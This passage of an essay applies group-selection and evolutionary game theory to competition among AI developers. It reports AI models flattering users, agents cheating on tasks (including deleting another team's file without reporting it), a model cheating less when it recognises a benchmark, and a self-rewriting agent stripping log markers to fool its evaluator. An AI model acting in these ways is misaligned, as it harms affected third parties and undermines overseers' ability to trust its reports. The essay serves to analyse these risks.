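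| Groups compared | Variation between groups | *B* must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries, genes | 0.5% | 199 × *C* |
| Neighbouring countries, survey answers | 8% | 11.5 × *C* |
| Clans or sections of one Kenyan people | 0.2–5.8% | 16 to 499 × *C* |
| Different Kenyan peoples | 8.7–21.5% | 3.7 to 10.5 × *C* |

Selection between large groups can therefore act on much more variation if the trait is cultural. The figures show only that such selection is possible. Some of the differences between countries may also come from wealth or government rather than from norms people learned from one another.

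Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) looked for evidence of selection between groups in anthropologists' reports from New Guinea. They found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups, depending on the region, broke up in each generation. The winners of a war seldom killed everyone, and the losers usually scattered to live with relatives and friends. They concluded that one beneficial norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 10% of the groups without a norm break up in each 25-year generation, none of the groups with it do, and the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The norm then takes about 520 years to go from a tenth of groups to half. Boyd and Richerson later showed in a model that a norm can spread much faster when people copy prosperous neighbours.

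None of this explains why people would care about a norm for its own sake. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* describes a possible order of events. In a typical run of its simulation, an ability to internalise norms evolved over about 1,200 generations. Groups then quickly diverged in behaviour, though not much in their genes, and cooperation rose steeply within about another 50 generations. If the simulation is roughly accurate, competition between groups spread cooperation among people who could already internalise norms.

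### Firms and trust

Companies resemble AI developers more than New Guinea clans do. Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele (2018) found that people whose firms faced more competition trusted others more. Trust also rose in American states where competition increased, among workers who moved to more competitive industries, and among laboratory players in groups that faced stronger competition. The researchers argue that a firm whose staff cooperate is more likely to survive, so people in competitive industries learn cooperative norms at work.

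In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition between groups greatly increased contributions to a common fund, even when players changed groups after every round. Selection in the usual sense can't explain this, because no group had time to fail and disappear. A simpler explanation is that people cooperate more when their group has something to win. The rivalry brought each player's interests closer to the group's. If it had been stronger than the competition within groups, contributing would have been the most profitable choice for each player as well. Even a completely selfish player would then have contributed, but would presumably have stopped when the rivalry ended.

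Competition can also affect trust and trustworthiness differently. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game. Players trusted more when they competed, whether within or between groups, but they were less trustworthy when competing with members of their own group. Surveys that measure only whether people think most others can be trusted would miss this difference. Research on markets is also divided, according to *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*. Competition sometimes rewards reliable sellers and sometimes crowds out moral concerns, depending on the institutions around it.

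### Pinker's objections

Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, thinks group selection adds little to what we already call history. Natural selection explains how blind copying errors can add up to something that looks designed. The Roman Empire arose differently. Its leaders chose their tactics deliberately, people measure its success by territory and wealth rather than by how many copies it left, and Rome itself conquered the Mediterranean, rather than the last in a long line of slightly altered copies.

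Pinker also doubts that group rivalry made individuals self-sacrificing. If it had, he argues, people would volunteer for dangerous duty as readily as they eat sweet food. States have mostly filled their armies with conscripts, mercenaries and slaves, and some posted soldiers behind the lines to shoot anyone who held back. Men who fight bravely tend to do so for a few comrades they regard as family. Pinker thinks kinship, reciprocity and concern for reputation are enough to explain human generosity, including generosity to strangers.

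The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replied that dividing selection into parts is ordinary practice. Animal breeders use models that track visible traits rather than genes, and these models predict well. Henrich suggests that Pinker's demand for purity would rule them out too. This is a good defence of the mathematics, and the Price equation can describe companies as well as clans. But Henrich's reply doesn't address Pinker's historical point. A group can win because its members care about one another, or because someone has organised them well and punishes deserters.

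Ordinary commercial success could make cooperative AI systems more common, even though developers plan their products deliberately. Whether this counts as natural selection hardly matters compared with why the systems cooperate. A company might beat its rivals with AI systems that work together perfectly because training made them obedient, like conscripts, and those systems would be no more likely to care about anyone.

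### The company as the group

The most natural way to apply the theory to AI is to treat each developer as a group and its models as the members:

| | Villages | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A village | A company that trains models |
| Member | A villager | A model, or one running copy of it |
| Trait | Turning up to repair the channels | A disposition to treat others well |
| Selection within the group | Idle villagers save a day's work | Staff keep the versions that score best |
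| Selection between groups | Villages grow, conquer or find imitators | Companies gain customers, investors or imitators |

A company might test two versions of a sales agent, one that scores higher by taking credit for other agents' sales and one that helps other agents and raises the company's total sales. If managers look only at individual scores, they keep the credit-taker, and selection within the company works against selection between companies. A rival that judges whole teams would keep the helper and might win the first company's customers.

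Competition between groups can favour cooperation more easily among AI companies than among villages. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a company that runs a single model has almost no inherited variation among its copies. If companies differ at all, *F* in the formula is then close to 1, and even a small benefit to the company can outweigh a cost to the individual copy. Selection within the company still acts before release, when training strengthens some answers over others and when staff choose between versions.

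The theory therefore gives a fairly good reason to expect AI systems from one company to cooperate with one another, but no reason to expect them to cooperate with outsiders. Hendrycks has warned that selection between groups tends to produce cruelty towards outsiders.

### Pleasing, cooperating and caring

"Cooperative" can describe an AI that pleases its customer, one that works well with other AI systems, or one that cares about people who aren't customers. A market might reward these traits very differently. For example, a woman might pay an AI agent to let out her holiday flat. The agent pleases her by keeping the flat full at a good price. It cooperates with other systems when it arranges a cleaning time with the cleaning firm's agent. It would show care for people who aren't customers if it turned down a stag party because the family next door has a new baby.

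Suppose the owner of a holiday flat pays for an AI agent that brings in bookings, and will stop using it if the bookings stop. She also benefits when her agent deals smoothly with the cleaner's agent, so the market gives developers some reason to build agents that work well with others. But such agents could also cooperate with the agents of nearby flats to keep prices high for travellers. The family next door doesn't pay for the agent, so competition favours agents that ignore them unless they complain to the owner, the council or a newspaper.

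Boudry and Friederich's example of airlines shows the same division. Safety helps airlines sell tickets because passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, but people who live under a flight path have had to rely largely on regulations to limit noise.

The three traits might still occur together by accident. In OpenAI's experiments with beneficial traits, rewarding good behaviour in health conversations improved behaviour on other subjects, so a company that trained its models to be honest with customers might also make them somewhat more honest with everyone else. That depends on how the company pleases its customers, because training a model to tell people the truth about their business plans probably affects its other behaviour differently from training it to praise them.

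### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

Even customers' approval can be a poor guide to what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but had to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) describes the model as having "turned openly obsequious". OpenAI's account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. In a later post the company admitted that people in small trials had liked the update, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

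OpenAI faced two opposing market pressures when a change made its model flatter users. Individual users rated the flattering responses highly, but people mocked them in public, which put OpenAI's reputation at risk. The company quickly reversed the change, which is mildly encouraging. But users noticed the flattery only because it was so crude, and a subtler version might have stayed.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. They were defending the ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, and many valued its warmth. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. So a small group was strongly attached to a model that most users gave up with little complaint. A company that earned most of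 its money from devoted users would have had a stronger reason to keep it.

AI models still flatter their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies by asking for help with decisions. Every model gave more considerations for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, and newer models were no worse than older ones on average. Stanford researchers, however, found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had faded with time but that sycophancy had grown, according to Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider. The two studies may have measured different things. Neither suggests that competition is removing flattery, and customers who want an AI that argues with them have few options.

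### How often agents cheat

Companies differ much more in how often their agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
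|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

One of the scenarios shows why a customer might not mind some cheating. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. The person who gave the order got the space, and the team that lost its file hadn't hired the agent.

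These differences are large enough for selection to act on, but much of the variation is within companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a far wider gap than between Google's best result and OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, although the estimate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. In the Price equation, that fall counts as change during transmission, not selection between companies, because Anthropic built a model that cheated less without any company having to go out of business.

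A model that cheats less than others isn't necessarily better in other ways. Google's newest models cheat comparatively often but are among the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers.

The tracker is only days old, so nobody can yet tell whether customers will reward honest agents. One experiment reviewed in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* offers some hope. It found that competition between sellers could largely eliminate the problem of trust once buyers had even a little information about past behaviour. Public cheating rates give buyers this kind of information, and they will help most where the buyer is the one harmed by the cheating.

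Developers might also compete to make their models look honest. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test where cheating was tempting, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, but if the pattern is general, customers who choose models by their published cheating rates will partly be choosing models that recognise tests.

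### A delay that helps competitors

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter on that post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making its models more capable to making them safer.

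The delay shows that competition still leaves AI developers some choice. It is not evidence that the market rewards caution, because customers, investors and staff have had only a few days to respond. Anthropic might gain if large customers prefer a careful supplier or if the announcement helps it hire, but it will lose business if the only effect is that its next model is late.

Cultural group selection gives little reason for hope about competition between AI developers. A village that repaired its shared channels gained an advantage over other villages. But if Anthropic slows down to develop AI more safely, everyone benefits, including its competitors, while only Anthropic bears the delay. Each company is therefore like a villager who does better by leaving the repairs to others. Selection between groups could favour companies that slow down for safety only if whole industries competed,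 such as America's against China's, and that competition might reward the industry that slowed down less.

Villages deal with this problem by agreeing on a norm and punishing people who break it, and companies would probably need something similar. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so the idea may be spreading by imitation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sees Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate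 the agreement.

### Whether the companies differ enough

The estimate from New Guinea assumed many groups and at least 20 generations. Among 500 villages, accidents unrelated to a group's norms would mostly cancel out. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so luck matters a great deal. If the most careful of five companies fails because a factory fire delays its chips, the field loses a fifth of its companies for reasons unrelated to their norms.

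Replacing one company with another is also slow compared with AI development. Suppose a company with 20% of the market has more trustworthy models, and this makes its sales grow 10% faster each year than everyone else's. It would need about 14.5 years to reach half the market. During that time it would have to keep its advantage through dozens of new models, while its competitors could copy what it was doing.

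Good norms are therefore more likely to spread by imitation, as they may have among villages. Hanson points out that innovations spread between firms, and norms should too. Developers already read the same papers and train on similar text, so a cheap method that made models more honest, and that customers liked, could reach most of the industry within a year or so. Imitation would spread a bad method just as fast and leave fewer alternatives to compare it with. When all 102 models flatter their users, customers can avoid the worst flatterers but have no model to switch to that doesn't flatter them.

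What competitors copy also depends on what they can see. A village that admired its neighbour's harvest could inspect the irrigation channels. An AI company can see a rival's sales, prices and public test scores, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the rival's model cares about anyone. If the model sells well, the company may copy its charm without copying any concern it has for people.

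## Whether evolutionary stability can predict the outcome of fast AI competition

If companies copy whatever sells, it may be possible to predict which AI systems will dominate the market, much as biologists predict which behaviour will become common in a species. Biologists often look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which no rare alternative can displace once it is common. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) credits John Maynard Smith and George Price with founding this approach in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). The approach predicts where competition will end if it goes on for long enough, but competition between AI systems may not last that long.

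### Hawks and doves

Let E(A, B) be the payoff, in offspring, to an animal that plays strategy A against one that plays B. A strategy S is an ESS if one of these conditions holds for every alternative T:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S)
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

When nearly everyone plays S, nearly every opponent also plays S, so the first condition means that a rare T does worse than S. If T does as well against S as S itself does, whether T spreads depends on how each does in the occasional meetings with T.

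In Maynard Smith's best-known example, two animals compete for food worth 4 offspring. Hawks fight until one is hurt, and the loser has 10 fewer offspring. Doves only threaten, and they retreat from hawks. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so they average −3. Two doves average 2.

| Payoff to the first animal | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
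| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, and a lone dove among hawks earns nothing while the hawks lose 3. If *h* is the share of hawks, hawks earn 4 − 7*h* and doves earn 2 − 2*h*, which are equal when *h* is 40%. Playing hawk 40% of the time is an ESS. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so the second condition applies. Against a dove, for example, the mixed strategy earns 2.8 and another dove earns only 2. But a population at this stable point averages 1.2 and a population of doves averages 2, so a stable outcome can be worse for everyone than an unstable one.

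The replicator equation describes how a population gets there. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, *f* its payoff and *f̄* the population's average payoff, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

For hawks this is *h*(1 − *h*)(2 − 5*h*), which is positive when *h* is below 40% and negative when it is above. The prediction assumes that the population is so large that luck averages out, variants start out rare, payoffs stay the same, offspring inherit their parents' strategies, and there is enough time for selection to finish.

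### How long selection takes

A variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rivals needs about 1,390 generations to grow from 0.01% of the population to 99%, or some 35,000 years for humans. If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, as Lo and Zhao assume in their model of helpfulness as insurance, the same change would take at least 350 years. Even fast AI competition may therefore run for too few generations for such a small advantage to determine the outcome.

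A variant would have to multiply about 2.5 times as fast as its rivals in each model generation to rise from 1% to 99% of the population in ten generations. A much better coding agent might manage that. Selection could therefore act quickly on large differences in price or skill, but slight differences in how well AIs treat people would barely affect which ones spread. This supports Christiano's argument about very slight care. A lineage that falls behind by a millionth in each generation because it uses resources to help the weak would take about 700,000 generations to halve in number relative to a rival.

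A population can also look well behaved for a long time while selection is making it less helpful. Lo and Zhao simulated AIs after people stopped restricting which ones could multiply. The share of helpful AIs averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%. The share typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to those levels.

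### Few lineages and changing payoffs

A simple model called the Moran process shows how much luck matters when there are few competitors. At each step, a copy of one member replaces a random member, and fitter members are copied more often. If one member of a population of 1,000 has a 10% advantage, its descendants have a 9% chance of taking over, compared with 0.1% without the advantage. In a population of five, the chances are 24% and 20%. With five leading AI companies, then, we would learn little about which strategy was best from seeing which company won.

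Payoffs also change with each new model. If the cost of injury in the hawk and dove game fell from 10 to 5, the stable share of hawks would rise from 40% to 80%, and a population that had been losing hawks could start gaining them. Similarly, a better monitor might make cheating unprofitable for AI agents until a cleverer agent made it profitable again a few months later. The equilibrium could keep changing before the market reaches it.

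Developers can also plan ahead. Two companies can foresee a damaging contest and either agree to avoid it or try to strike first, whereas evolution can't select against hawks on the basis of future fights among their descendants.

Companies can copy a rival's idea within days. The replicator equation can describe copying as well as reproduction, as long as people are more likely to copy those who do better. Zheng and colleagues report that imitation explained about 62% of strategic choices in one behavioural experiment, but that people often responded to others' choices rather than their earnings. A company that copies a popular feature without knowing whether it makes money may spread a strategy that the equation predicts will decline.

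Payoffs alone can't always predict whether players will cooperate, because the result can also depend on how they learn. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, two reinforcement learners played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. With the same payoffs, they cooperated at a high level if they gave weight to past experience and future rewards, but defected if they ignored past experience.

### Games that never settle

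Like the cooperators in Frank's example, a customer who audits her AI agents will stop checking once they behave, and the agents will then gain by cheating again. An equilibrium exists with some auditing and some cheating, but learners may never reach it. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that in two-player games of this kind, the players keep reacting to each other's last move, in either a regular cycle or an irregular pattern.

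Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two simulated players, Alice and Bob, 50 possible moves each and drew the payoffs at random. Each player kept a score *Q* for every move and updated it like this:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The number *α* is how much of the past the players forget at each step. They then played moves with higher scores more often.

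In some games, both players settled on a fixed strategy. In many others, their strategies cycled or varied chaotically, so that long-term prediction was practically impossible. A player could favour a move for a while and later play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Strategies usually settled when one player's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, but usually not when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. If the players forget nothing, this way of learning is equivalent to the replicator equation, so the unpredictability isn't limited to an unusual kind of learner.

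*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports that this kind of complex behaviour becomes almost universal as the number of players grows. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, confirm that large games are often unlearnable even when each player has only two choices. Whether learning settles depends mainly on how fast the players forget and how competitive the game is.

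Real markets may be easier to learn than random games. An equilibrium can also be informative even if nobody reaches it. In the standard version of rock–paper–scissors, under the replicator equation, the shares of the three strategies cycle forever, but each averages one third over time. A regulator could perhaps predict the average rate of cheating in the same way, though the average would be little help if one bad month did permanent damage.

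### Adaptation that is faster than selection

AI systems can change without waiting for better ones to replace them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compared three ways a population can adapt to new conditions. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members take the first action, because a lineage whose members all do the same thing dies out as soon as the other action succeeds. At the start, one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already follows this 60% rule, and everyone else follows the old 40% rule.

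Under Darwinian evolution, the two rules stay fixed and only the lineages' shares change. Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the old lineage also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate variants of themselves, an evaluator picks the best, and that one then learns. The population took this long, on average, to eliminate 99% of the growth it was losing by being badly adapted:

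| Kind of evolution | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty". In their example, making that lineage ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. The other two processes largely avoid the penalty because the old lineage can improve. In the same example, Lamarckian evolution has a faster long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if learning closes at least 8% of the gap per generation.

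Suppose, however, that the evaluator wrongly favours taking the first action 55% of the time. The learners reach 55% just as fast and stay there. Generating more variants only makes them reach it sooner. Selection still favours the rare lineage that follows the 60% rule, but its advantage is now about 0.5% per generation. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. Over any reasonable planning period, the AIs would do what their evaluators rewarded rather than what was evolutionarily stable.

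Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Its evaluators used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent had only pretended to use a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

The order in which an AI learns things can also affect what it has learned. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao model agents that must either finish a task or obey a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards finishing in 80% of generations and obedience in the other 20%. An agent that always finishes succeeds 80% of the time, while one that finishes 80% of the time and obeys 20% of the time succeeds only 68% of the time. Yet the lineage that mixes the two does better in the long run, because the lineage that always finishes dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience.

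Agents that learn from experience gradually find the right mixture, but later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo it. This takes longer if they had more experience beforehand, unless they forget old experience. They may also start breaking the rule occasionally long before their main tendency changes. Calculating the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) for the final environment would not show any of these effects.

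Harris's model of AIs that design their own successors drops the assumption that offspring resemble their parents. The possible designs form a tree, in which each design leads to new ones and never back to an old one. Average fitness need not rise, because an AI that excels at its own work may design poor successors. A lineage's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do over many generations.

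Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level the AIs can reach if that level is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only copy itself. Developers could do something similar by keeping and running old models. This would stop good designs from being lost, but it would also preserve a deceptive design that scored highly. The model leaves out communication and strategic behaviour between AIs, so it can't show what they would do if they saw a rival catching up.

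### Races between developers

Researchers have also used evolutionary game theory to study AI companies. In an early example, *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model developers racing towards a large prize. Each developer can either work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners makes a developer faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

Suppose the risk of a setback is 70% and the prize is large enough that smaller payoffs along the way don't matter. If two safe developers race, they share the prize, and each share is worth 0.5. A developer who cuts corners against a safe one wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but has only a 30% chance of keeping it, so the expected payoff is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.

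| Payoff per unit of time | Against a safe developer | Against one who cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Cuts corners** | 0.45 | 0.225 |

Safe development and cutting corners are both evolutionarily stable, because no developer gains by switching away from the strategy everyone else uses. With these payoffs, safe development spreads only if more than about 82% of developers are already safe. Predicting the outcome of the race therefore requires knowing the initial share of safe developers as well as the stability conditions.

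Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 developers who copied successful ones and occasionally tried something else. They found that, at this speed, safety prevails only if the risk of a setback is above 78%, although developers as a group are better off with safety once the risk exceeds 33%. Between 33% and 78%, regulation would help. Below 33%, they think it could do harm by slowing useful innovation. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so regulation could be worthwhile at lower risks if a setback also hurt people outside the race. Safe strategies also do better when the prize is very far off, because developers then care more about their earnings along the way.

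Later models add other ways of influencing developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), bad publicity can push selfish developers towards safety, but not if the reporting is unreliable or safety costs too much. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide when to use an AI and how often to check its work. In this model, unsafe developers persist or take over when punishment is weak. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), most models in this field still assume that the winner takes everything, whereas several advanced AI systems might coexist.

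Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race on 338 people playing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps, with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, if they had fallen behind, or if their own first choice had been unsafe. These last results come from analyses the researchers added after their planned tests found nothing, so they need repeating. If they hold up, telling developers how dangerous a race is may reduce unsafe choices less than easing their fear of losing it.

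### Unstable promises and early winners

Stability analysis is better at showing which arrangements will fail than at predicting what will happen. Suppose developers promise one another to work safely, nobody checks, and the risk of a setback is 50%. In the race above, a developer who breaks the promise earns 0.75 while the others earn 0.5, so the promise is unlikely to last unless something changes those payoffs. This conclusion doesn't depend on blind variation or thousands of generations, and developers who plan ahead will notice sooner that they can earn more by breaking the promise.

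Anyone designing a treaty between AI companies, or a market for AI agents, can therefore look for a strategy that would profit when few participants use it, and change the rules until they find none. If such a strategy exists, the rules need fixing, however fast the technology is moving. Finding none doesn't guarantee that the rules will hold, because designers can't check strategies that nobody has thought of.

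A strategy that would fail in the long run can still win permanently if it gains a large enough lead first. In Lo and Zhao's insurance example, a lineage that never helps people dies out at the first general failure, and failures occur in 5% of generations. There is a 60% chance that ten generations will pass without one. In that case, the unhelpful lineage will have about 1.7 times as many instances as one that helps half the time. If it uses that lead to become a singleton, or to learn to repair itself, the next failure may come too late for a more helpful lineage to replace it.
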